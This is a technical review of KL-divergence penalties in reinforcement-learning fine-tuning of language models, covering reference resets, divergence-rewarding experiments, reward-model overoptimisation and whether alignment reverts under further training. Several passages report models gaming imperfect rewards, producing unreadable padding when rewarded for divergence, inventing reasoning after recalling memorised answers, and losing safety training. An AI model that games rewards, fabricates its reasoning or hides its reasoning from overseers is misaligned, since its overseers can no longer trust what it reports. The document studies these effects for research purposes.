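A strong penalty can keep KL(π‖π_ref) small while KL(π_ref‖π) stays large, because only the second grows without limit as training makes one of the reference's behaviours rarer. Suppose the reference uses each of two methods half the time. If training cuts one method to 0.1%, KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.69 nats and KL(π_ref‖π) is 2.8. If training cuts it to one in a million, KL(π‖π_ref) barely changes, but KL(π_ref‖π) rises to 6.2. At β = 0.1, the penalty reduces reward by at most 0.07, even if the model stops using the method entirely.

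In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on AIME 2024 peaked, then continued from that checkpoint with different KL penalties, using the checkpoint as the reference policy. Without a penalty, the score began to fall at once, even though training rewards kept rising. Penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A penalty of 1 prevented it, but the model stopped improving.

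Over 100 further steps, stronger penalties greatly reduced KL(π‖π_ref), while KL(π_ref‖π) fell much more slowly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model had narrowed to a few patterns that worked on the training problems and had lost others that would have worked on new ones.

This explanation is incomplete for their main runs, which put k3 in the loss. On average, that penalty should resist the loss of a reference behaviour at each token, but it acts only on text that the tuned model writes. Once the model has nearly abandoned a method, it seldom samples the token that begins that method, so the corrective updates are large but very rare. The model also rarely reaches the method's later steps, so the penalty can do little to preserve them. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline and stagnation with k2 in the loss, where its gradient does match that of KL(π‖π_ref) at each token.

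They replace the penalty with examples, adding one correct response from the reference to each group of attempts so that the model keeps practising methods it might otherwise lose. They also optimise a mixture of the current model and the reference. Together, these changes let the AIME score keep rising where the DAPO run had declined. They also tried penalising divergence from the original base model instead of the best checkpoint, but performance deteriorated rapidly.

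### Resetting the reference

Developers can keep a penalty without tying the model to its original behaviour by periodically replacing the reference with the current model. The penalty then limits how far the model moves in each stage of training, but not how far it moves overall. If each stage reaches its best policy, it multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). After i stages, the odds have multiplied by exp(i/β), the same as in a single stage with a penalty of β/i. With β = 1, a success rate that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7% after one stage, but it reaches 60% after five and 99.6% after ten.

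DeepSeek replaced the reference policy every 400 steps when it trained R1-Zero, a version of R1 made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 of these intervals.

NVIDIA's developers used a different schedule in the long training runs behind ProRL. According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), they set β to 0.0001 and reset the reference when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. They had observed that the penalty could dominate the loss as the model moved away from the reference, leaving little room for further learning. Performance in the first run eventually became unstable and declined, but after a reset it improved again in a second run with the same settings. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's stored averages of past gradients, so the new reference may not fully explain the recovery.

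Resetting the reference can also work better than weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with a schedule that keeps the original reference but lowers the penalty coefficient to β/i in stage i. The two methods have the same best policy if every stage converges. The schedule did better than a fixed β, and resets did better than the schedule. The proposed reason is that each new reference keeps the model near responses that the learned reward model scores reliably. That advantage might be smaller in RLVR, where an automatic check replaces the reward model.

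### Which recipes keep the penalty

Recent open recipes differ on whether to penalise divergence from a reference at all. *DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length may need to move far from its starting point. *Olmo 3* (2025) drops it to allow less restricted updates, and reports that this caused neither instability nor over-optimisation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because the two GPUs used for training didn't have enough memory to hold a reference model as well as the model being trained.

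DeepSeek has kept the penalty but adjusts it by subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. NVIDIA also kept a penalty, arguing in *Scaling Up RL* that dropping it makes most sense for base models that haven't yet had supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA's ProRL started from a model that could already reason at length, so there was more to preserve. The starting model can't be the only consideration, because R1-Zero started from a base model without supervised fine-tuning and still used a penalty.

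In 2026, several developers of models that use tools over many turns left out the KL penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert also worked on TMax, a recipe for training agents that operate a computer through text commands. In tests for TMax, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

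On-policy training without a KL penalty moved models relatively little, so dropping the penalty doesn't necessarily send a model far from its base. Most recipes also limit each step by clipping, which stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion since the model generated the batch. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a 1% probability can rise to about 1.2% before clipping takes effect, and it needs about 22 batches at that rate to reach 50%. *DAPO* raises the limit to 28%, which reduces this to about 16 batches. However, Ritter and colleagues point out that clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, so one large step can carry the model well past the limit.

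Some recipes, including the off-policy method of Ritter and colleagues, instead penalise divergence from the model that generated the training responses. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses such a penalty in its GRPO baseline, with β = 0.04. Without it, GRPO collapsed when rewards were sparse and came only at the end of a response, and its error rate rose during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) regularly updates its reference model for a similar purpose. Its reward favours short reasoning, and a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason.

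A KL penalty towards the original model can also stabilise training on responses from outdated copies of the model. Shah and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an arithmetic puzzle. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 kept training stable in cases where it was otherwise unstable, provided they used the k1 estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss.

Tool use makes this kind of instability more common. An agent's attempt may take more than 20 turns, and the model in training keeps changing during that time. The software that generates text may also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In the TMax experiments that Lambert describes, instabilities were absent below five turns and increased beyond ten. Newer methods address this by ignoring tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling and training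 models, which lets the model move away from its original behaviour over many updates.

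## What does a large divergence show?

A large divergence from the reference policy shows that training substantially changed the model's output probabilities on the prompts tested. It doesn't show which behaviours changed, whether the changes were useful, or how easily training could change other behaviours.

If fine-tuning moves even one model by dozens of nats, that is enough to disprove the claim that earlier training leaves models unable to move. It doesn't show that training could replace every one of the base model's defaults. In the GRPO runs by Chen, Razin and colleagues, the same Llama model moved about 27 times as far on an arithmetic puzzle as on instruction following, so the distance on one task would have been a poor guide to the distance on the other.

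### How much of the divergence belongs to the behaviour?

Suppose a tuned model diverges from its base model by 60 nats per response, and it now checks its answers in 90% of responses, up from 1%. If we split the divergence into a behaviour term and a remainder, the rise in checking accounts for 3.8 nats. Changes in how the model checks may add to this, so 3.8 nats is a minimum. The other 56 nats could come from phrasing, formatting, longer responses or random drift during training. A model that still checked its answers only 1% of the time could also diverge by 60 nats.

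A small divergence is more informative about individual behaviours than a large one, because it limits how much the frequency of any behaviour can have changed. At 0.1 nats, a behaviour that occurred 1% of the time under the reference policy can have risen to at most about 8%. At 60 nats, a behaviour that now occurs 90% of the time could have started at 90%, at 1% or at one in 10²⁹.

Changes in wording can easily add more to the total divergence than changes in decisions. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) treats a reasoning model as alternating between writing a passage and deciding what to do next, such as whether to stop. Each decision adds one log ratio to the divergence, while each passage adds one for every token. A shift in wording that averages 0.02 nats per token over 2,000 tokens therefore adds 40 nats, over ten times as much as the rise in checking.

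### Why the divergence is easy to increase

A tuned model can increase its divergence by writing almost anything that the reference is unlikely to write. Suppose the reference nearly always stops after giving its answer, but has a one in 1,000 chance of writing an extra full stop instead. A tuned model that always writes the full stop adds ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, to its divergence. The reference may then give further full stops a higher probability. Even if that probability is 50% for each one, another 300 add 208 nats, over 50 times as much as the rise in checking.

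KL divergence has no general upper limit, but for a particular reference it can't exceed ln(1/p), where p is the probability of the reference's least likely response. This limit is low in the example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which has only five possible outputs, but it is too high to matter for a language model. If the least likely token at each of 5,000 positions has a probability of one in a billion, the limit is over 100,000 nats.

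This makes divergence a poor thing to reward. Suppose training adds β for each nat of KL(π‖π_ref) instead of charging for it. The objective is then convex in π, so some policy that always gives the same response to a prompt achieves the highest value. That response maximises

r(x, y) + β ln(1/π_ref(y|x)),

where r is the task reward. If β is small enough for a correct answer to be worth writing, the best response is a correct solution padded with the least likely text that fits within the token limit.

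### Experiments that rewarded divergence

Researchers in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, rewarded small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for diverging from the reference policy. They wanted to know whether the models would develop reasoning that was useful but unreadable. They trained the models with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using KL coefficients between −0.001 and −0.1. A negative coefficient turns the usual penalty for divergence into a reward.

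The models often kept their accuracy and their normal reasoning, then added random or repeated tokens at the end. In one response, a correct calculation was followed by hundreds of punctuation marks. This part of the divergence can't have helped solve the problem, because it came after the answer. When the researchers asked what the strange tokens meant, the models couldn't explain them.

The junk depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model writes unlikely tokens during training. At a temperature of 0.3 and a coefficient of −0.05, models often stayed fully readable through two passes over the data, probably because they rarely produced any junk for training to reinforce. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%, a temperature of 0.3 cuts the chance of the rarer one to about two in ten million, while a temperature of 1.5 raises it to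 4.5%.

Before training, the tuned model and the reference are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. A reward for divergence therefore has no effect at first and can only amplify differences that other updates have created. The researchers concluded that the low-temperature models had stayed close to the reference, but readable text isn't enough to establish this. A model that always opened with the same rare but ordinary sentence would be readable and still far from the reference.

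GRPO's usual KL term acts like KL(π_ref‖π) on newly sampled responses, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) also shows. Some of these runs may therefore have rewarded a different quantity from the one usually reported. With a negative coefficient, this term rewards a model for rarely doing what the reference usually does. Continuing to write after the answer is one way to do that, so both directions of the divergence encourage padding.

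In *To Reason or to Fabricate*, Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) wanted to move a model away from a shortcut, in which it recalls a memorised answer and then invents the reasoning. They didn't directly reward KL divergence from a shortcut policy, because a model could increase it without limit by writing text that the shortcut policy almost never produces. Instead, they used a judge that compares the model's correct attempts with attempts written after seeing the answer. The judge's score can't exceed 1, so once an attempt wins the comparison, making it stranger doesn't raise the score further. On five mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 55.5% with this method and 54.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

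### Rewarding unusual steps in correct answers

Encouraging a model to take unusual steps can improve its accuracy if only correct answers count. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Rebellious Student*, start from two predictions for each token in a correct attempt. The "student" is the model given only the problem, and the "teacher" is the same model given a correct solution as well. When the student gives a token more probability than the teacher does, the model has taken a step that the solution didn't suggest and still reached the right answer. Their method, RLRT, strengthens such steps by changing the advantage A to

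A × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(P_student/P_teacher, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)],

where "clip" keeps the ratio within the given limits. For base models, λ was 0.5 and the best ε was 1, so a token's advantage could grow or shrink by at most half. Wrong attempts received the ordinary GRPO update.

The table shows accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | RLRT |
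|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8% | 31.7% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.7% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.2% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6% | 70.4% | 72.0% |

RLRT's gains over GRPO were largest for the base models. On AIME 2024, for example, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% before training, 15.0% after GRPO and 22.5% after RLRT. With Qwen3-8B-Base, RLRT also stayed ahead of GRPO on two sets of AIME problems as the number of attempts rose from 1 to 256.

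RLRT moved models further from the base model than GRPO did. On 30 problems that the base model rarely solved, RLRT produced far more high-divergence positions. About half of the trained model's top 20 candidates at those positions were new, whereas GRPO kept about 80% of the base model's candidates. RLRT was also more than ten times as likely to turn a token with a base probability below 0.001 into the most likely choice. Raising such a token to 50% requires a KL divergence of at least 2.8 nats at that position.

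These results show that reinforcement learning can make tokens that the base model rarely picks more likely while improving accuracy. They don't show that the rare tokens caused the improvement, since some may only be different wording. Replacing just those tokens with the base model's choices would test this directly. The GRPO runs also left out the division by the standard deviation, which RLRT kept, and this difference may account for part of the gap between the two.

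Kim and colleagues had to restrict the change in weighting to correct answers. When they also applied it to wrong ones, training went well at first, but responses then grew longer and more random, and training collapsed at around step 40.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) rewarded distance from a frozen reference more directly. They trained a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on logic puzzles, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with a variant of GRPO. A correct attempt earned a bonus if its 100 least likely tokens were especially unlikely under the reference compared with those of other correct attempts at the same puzzle. The bonus could not exceed 0.2, so increasingly strange text would not keep raising it.

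Given 32 attempts at each of 100 hard olympiad problems, the model solved 36% of them at least once with the bonus and 29% without it. Accuracy on single attempts barely changed, at 3.2% with the bonus and 2.8% without it. The evidence for a real difference in the number of problems solved is fairly weak. Sixteen problems were solved only with the bonus and nine only without it, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

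The bonus changed how the model reasoned. Ordinary reinforcement learning had cut backtracking by 80%, and the bonus restored it to its earlier level. But on the 16 problems that only the bonus-trained model solved, just 3 of its 24 correct attempts contained the backtracking patterns Maniparambil and colleagues identified, so most of those successes must have another explanation.

Multiplying novelty by quality has a similar effect to rewarding only correct answers. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel et al., 2026) trained one model to write short prompts that help a second, frozen model give creative responses. The reward includes how far those responses are from typical ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by a quality score. A novel but poor response therefore earns almost nothing. Out of 64 responses per prompt, an average of 22.8 were novel, good and distinct from one another,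 compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the responding model directly. The second model's weights never changed, so its usual responses were defaults that a different prompt could shift.

### When quality falls as divergence grows

A model may also diverge because it is exploiting mistakes in the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before reasoning models became common. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models to predict its preferences. They then optimised language models against the proxies, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

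The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to improve. With d as the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), the gold score R followed

R = d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence. A model far out on either curve is no better than the one it started from, despite having moved much further than the best model.

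In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning diverged much further from the reference policy than best-of-n sampling did to achieve similar scores. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a model. They also note that some changes increase the divergence without affecting the scores, and that a tiny but well-chosen change can alter behaviour substantially.

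*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. Models with less capacity or a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length.

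With a better reward model, a policy can move further from the reference policy before quality suffers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeatedly collected new preferences, retrained the reward model on all the preferences so far and restarted the policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but by less in later rounds.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful amount of divergence depends on the preference data. In their model, gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, the average gain is at most

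σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2sM)}),

where s is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If s is 1, then 600 comparisons can support gains up to a divergence of 7.1 nats, and 300,000 can support them up to 13.3. Moving further can't raise this limit, however large the divergence becomes.

Tests of the predicted effect of more data used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M, although ln M fitted nearly as well in several tests. The tests used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled responses, without training a policy, but in a real training run much of the divergence might come from changes that don't affect the score.

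Distance from the initial policy doesn't always explain differences in performance. *CriticHack* (2026) compared robot policies trained with different visual rewards. The training adjusted its learning rate to keep the divergence of each update near a fixed target. The policies ended at similar distances from the initial policy, but some performed better than others.

### How to report a measured divergence

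Researchers can make a divergence much easier to interpret by reporting how often the behaviour occurred before and after training, on the same prompts. Readers can calculate the behaviour term from these two rates, and a modest sample is often enough. If 3 of 300 base-model responses show the behaviour, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If training raises the rate to 90%, the behaviour term is between 2.9 and 5.3 nats, which is a narrow range compared with a total divergence of 60 nats.

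Researchers can split the divergence between parts of a response, because the chain rule makes it a sum over positions. *Features as Rewards* (2026) does something similar for a model trained to make fewer factual errors. It averages the divergence separately over supported and unsupported claims, using KL(base‖tuned) on text from the base model and KL(tuned‖base) on text from the tuned model, so the samples match the distribution that each KL divergence averages over.

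A control run shows how much a model changes when the reward contains no useful information. It uses the same prompts, settings and number of steps, but assigns rewards at random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defines such a reward as a fair coin toss that doesn't depend on the prompt or the response. The table gives an invented example for the model that learned to check its answers.

| Part of the response | Divergence with real rewards | Divergence with random rewards |
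|---|---|---|
| Opening words | 1.2 nats | 0.1 nats |
| Reasoning, including any checks | 14.0 nats | 9.0 nats |
| Final answer | 0.8 nats | 0.4 nats |
| Text after the final answer | 44.0 nats | 1.0 nats |
| Whole response | 60.0 nats | 10.5 nats |
| Responses with a check | 1% to 90% | 1% to 2% |

Most of the 60 nats comes from text after the answer, which is unrelated to checking. The opening and the reasoning contribute 15.2 nats, and the rise in checking accounts for at least 3.8 of them. Since checking hardly increased with random rewards, the real rewards probably caused the rise. The KL divergences from two changes to a model don't generally add up, so subtracting 10.5 from 60 doesn't give the real rewards' contribution.

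One control run isn't enough, since random rewards can have large and unpredictable effects. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint's arithmetic accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points, and in its best run accuracy rose from 13.5% to 57%. The earlier checkpoint gained only 2.9 points on average.

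The control also needs the same prompts. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

A simpler check is to measure the untrained model's divergence from itself with the same software used in the main comparison. The true value is zero, so any other result is error from the software. This check is worth doing before interpreting a very large divergence, which Lambert notes can indicate a bug or a broken model.

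## Do habits from earlier training persist or return?

A fine-tuned model can fall back on habits from earlier training even after it has moved far from its base model. In the best-documented cases, either the old habit earned more reward or the new training examples taught it, so these cases can be explained without a force that pulls the model back to its original state. Models also keep following familiar patterns when their instructions or surroundings change, although modest further training can weaken some of these habits.

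### Reasoning that drifts into English

Most open models learn mainly from English text, but many answer a Korean question in Korean. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning can undo this tendency to answer in the language of the question. The researchers translated GSM8K into five languages and trained small models on each version with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. They measured how much of the models' reasoning, excluding formulas, was in the language of the prompt.

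Before training, OLMo2-1B wrote 93.7% of its words in Korean when it worked on Korean problems. After training, it wrote 14.3% in Korean and nearly all the rest in English. Its accuracy rose by 39.9 percentage points to 46.5%. The table compares this run with some of the others.

| Model | Language of the problems | English words before | English words after | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
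| OLMo2-1B | Korean | 5.2% | 83.5% | 39.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Korean | 7.6% | 14.7% | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 16.0% | 96.8% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Korean | 1.2% | 3.1% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 0.7% | 0.5% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Thai | 9.4% | 89.9% | 31.7 |

OLMo2-1B drifted into English in all five languages. Llama drifted only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai, in each case the language where the model had used the most English before training. This is consistent with coverage playing a role, since a model that already writes some English produces more English attempts for reinforcement learning to reward.

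Harder problems can also cause the drift. After 2,000 steps on GSM8K alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B still wrote 94% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added harder problems, the share at the same point was 14.5%. Its accuracy on a Korean version of MATH-500 was 46.7%, compared with 27.1% when trained on GSM8K alone.

### Inertia or the more rewarding language?

The reward better explains why these models switched to English on Korean problems than resistance to change does. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the model reasons in English or Korean, and English attempts succeed more often. Although English dominated pre-training, the models reasoned in Korean by default on these problems, and would have continued to if they had simply resisted change.

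Suppose 5% of a model's attempts are in English and succeed 60% of the time, while its Korean attempts succeed 45% of the time. Discarding the failures and retraining on the rest multiplies the odds of English by 0.60/0.45, or 1.33. After about ten rounds, half the attempts are in English. On harder problems, where English attempts succeed 30% of the time and Korean attempts 10%, the odds triple each round and English passes half within three rounds. Going from 5% to 95% English requires a KL divergence of only about 2.7 nats.

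The researchers tried several ways to stop Llama-3.2-3B from switching to English on Ukrainian problems.

| Change to training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Reward for Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Discard attempts that are mostly English | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Sample at a temperature of 0.8 instead of 1 | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Add Korean problems | 72.1% | 0.0% |
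| Add Korean, Chinese and English problems | 63.5% | 79.6% |

The language reward added half the share of Ukrainian words to the reward for a correct answer. If the accuracies in the table also held during training, the English-writing model would earn an average of 0.71 under this rule and the Ukrainian-writing model would earn 1.03. The weight used was 0.5, but any weight above about 0.1 would have made Ukrainian earn more than English. The model therefore ended up writing in the language that earned more reward, both with and without the language reward.

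Lowering the temperature doesn't change the reward for any response, but it also prevented most of the drift. It probably left fewer English attempts to reinforce. Similarly, runs in the key-and-hammer experiment failed when the model rarely tried the hammer. Reinforcing successful attempts would produce the same drift without any strategy, although *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* describes the models as choosing English strategically.

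Earlier training still matters because it made English Qwen's stronger language for reasoning. After fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the easy and hard problems, Qwen wrote 94.5% of its words on MATH-500 in Korean but solved only 30.9% of the problems. The GRPO model that had drifted into English solved 46.7%.

In a larger model, OLMo-2-7B, much of the gain from GRPO training on Chinese problems seems to have come from the model using its English skills on Chinese prompts. After training, it reasoned almost entirely in English. The share of test problems it solved only when they were in English fell from 36% to 10%, while the share it solved in both languages rose from 46% to 80%.

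### The theory of elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that models generally tend to return to their pre-trained behaviour, which they call elasticity. They apply this idea to alignment, meaning fine-tuning towards behaviour that developers want, such as refusing harmful requests. They define a model as elastic if a simple procedure can bring it back close to its earlier behaviour with far less data than the alignment used.

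They treat a language model as a way to compress text. A program can use the model to encode a text in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to the text. Training a model to predict a data set therefore makes it better at compressing that data set. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and larger data sets count for more in the total number of bits.

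Ji and colleagues prove that if a model's pre-training set is k times as large as its alignment set, adding a small third data set changes the model's compression of the alignment data k times as fast as its compression of the pre-training data, up to a constant factor. For example, if a model learns from a million pre-training examples and 1,000 alignment examples, 100 new examples equal 10% of the alignment data but only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

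They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the stiffer spring less. Data set size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL(π‖data) corresponds to stretch. Because the pre-training data set is larger than the alignment data set, further training changes KL(π‖data) less for the pre-training data.

A first experiment tested whether models resist moving away from pre-training. Researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three data sets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, but the gap varied. In one case the losses were 0.167 backward and 0.235 forward, and in another they were almost equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721.

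A lower SFT loss doesn't show that the model started closer to the policy it was trained to imitate, because the loss also depends on how predictable the training responses are. If the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text, the loss would be lower when training back towards them, even if the divergence were the same in both directions.

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested whether more deeply aligned models revert faster. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (either favourable film reviews or safe replies) and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples started with better scores, but after a small amount of negative training their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then slowed. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models pre-trained on more data.

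### Does anything pull the model back?

A language model's weights change only when someone trains it again, so it doesn't return to an earlier state on its own as a stretched spring does when released. In the second experiment, the models lost the positive behaviour while training on examples of its opposite. Ji and colleagues also cite studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. Those studies are better evidence that earlier behaviour can return without opposing examples, though harmless examples may still teach a model to comply with any request.

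The theorem's setting also differs from that of the experiments. The theorem describes a model trained on all three data sets together, but developers usually fine-tune in sequence and may not revisit the pre-training data. It assumes that probabilities in every data set follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, an assumption Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation.

The theorem's definition of compression also conflicts with how Ji and colleagues interpret it. The theorem uses a normalised rate, defined as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value means better compression, but they interpret rising values as worse compression. As written, the theorem can support a claim about how fast the two values change, but not the claim that both get worse.

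They found the same pattern when they trained on negative examples first and positive ones second. This could mean that models return to a pre-trained state between the two extremes, or that strong habits are easy to reverse wherever they came from.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, develop the more general explanation. They derive how supervised fine-tuning changes a, the probability of an aligned response. In the simplest case, a single token decides whether the response is aligned, and each update affects only the predictions at that point. The change in a is then proportional to

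a(1 − a) × (driving force + rebound force).

The driving force depends on whether the training data favours aligned or non-aligned tokens. The rebound force is

−a·C₁ + (1 − a)·C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ measure how concentrated the model's aligned and non-aligned choices are. Each is a sum of squared probabilities within its group, equal to 1 if the model always uses one wording and 0.1 if it uses ten wordings equally often.

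Suppose the aligned choices have a total probability a of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over ten non-aligned wordings. The rebound force is −0.89 if there is one aligned wording, but −0.08 if the aligned probability is spread evenly over ten. Narrow training examples may therefore make alignment easier to reverse. Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of safety training data and report results consistent with this.

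The pre-training distribution doesn't appear in this formula. The rebound force arises because each supervised fine-tuning update depends on the difference between the training data and the model's current predictions. If the data matches those predictions exactly, the two forces cancel and the model doesn't move. The same formula makes strongly misaligned states easier to reverse, so it doesn't specifically favour a return to pre-training.

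However, this simple case can't fully explain Ji and colleagues' results. If each group has one wording and all the new data is non-aligned, the rate of change of a is proportional to a²(1 − a). A model at 99% initially changes about 15 times more slowly than one at 67%, and the model that starts higher stays higher after the same training. Yet Ji and colleagues found that models with more positive training ended up lower. Narrower outputs might explain this. Updates that affect many prompts at once, which the full version of the theory allows, might also explain it.

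Alignment training can also have lasting effects. Huang and colleagues aligned models, weakened the alignment with other training, and then aligned them again. The second alignment was much faster than the first. They saw this with safety training, with positive or negative sentiment, and with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. A model that seems to have returned to its old behaviour may therefore still differ from the original.

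*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea of elasticity to individual training examples. It identifies the examples most likely to cause reversion as those whose targets differ greatly from the aligned model's predictions. On this account, too, reversion depends on the content of the new data as well as the model's history.

### Familiar solutions to altered problems

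Some habits show up when a user changes a familiar problem. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote 84 variations on competition problems and 80 questions based on well-known puzzles, each with a different solution from the original. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the classic version.

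To separate this behaviour from misunderstanding, they counted only attempts whose opening paragraphs reflected the changed conditions, as judged by another language model. The table shows accuracy on these attempts.

| Model | Altered AIME problems | Altered MATH-500 problems | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, without long reasoning | 45.1% | 50.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, with long reasoning | 33.3% | 34.6% | 38.3% |
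| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.7% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.1% | 48.6% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without long reasoning | 58.6% | 56.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with long reasoning | 50.5% | 56.4% | 69.4% |

Long reasoning reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy on every set, while Gemini's scores on two of the three sets hardly changed. Qwen3-32B uses the same weights with and without long reasoning, so it could often follow the altered conditions but failed to do so when it reasoned at length. Accuracy dropped sharply once more than about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution than to the new one.

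Stopping Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy over all attempts on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but cut its accuracy on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. The best of three reminders to follow the problem as stated raised accuracy on the altered problems to 42.7% without reducing it on the originals.

Jang and colleagues call this rigidity a limitation of models trained with reinforcement learning, but they don't identify which part of that training causes it. Their comparisons can't isolate the cause, because some of the models, including DeepSeek-R1, also had supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning. The familiar solutions could come from pre-training, fine-tuning or both.

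A little training can make models somewhat better at following instructions about their reasoning. In April 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian reported for METR, an independent evaluator, that training on 240 examples raised compliance from 2.9% to 8.8%.

### Familiar rules in changed surroundings

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, tested models on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which movable blocks of text set the rules. "Wall is stop" makes walls solid, and "wall is you" lets the player control the walls. The researchers built 45 levels with familiar rules, 45 with rules that contradict common sense and 50 in which the rules change during play.

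| System | Familiar rules | Contradictory rules | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing moves directly | 57.8% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing a program to play | 68.9% | 31.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, choosing moves directly | 8.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary fine-tuning and a search program | 88.9% | 60.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with paired fine-tuning and a search program | 93.3% | 75.6% | 62.0% |
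| People | 95.6% | 82.2% | 78.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 26 of the 45 levels with familiar rules but only 6 of those with contradictory ones. People's scores fell much less. Xu and colleagues attribute the models' failures to semantic inertia, in which learned associations such as "walls block movement" override the rules in the prompt.

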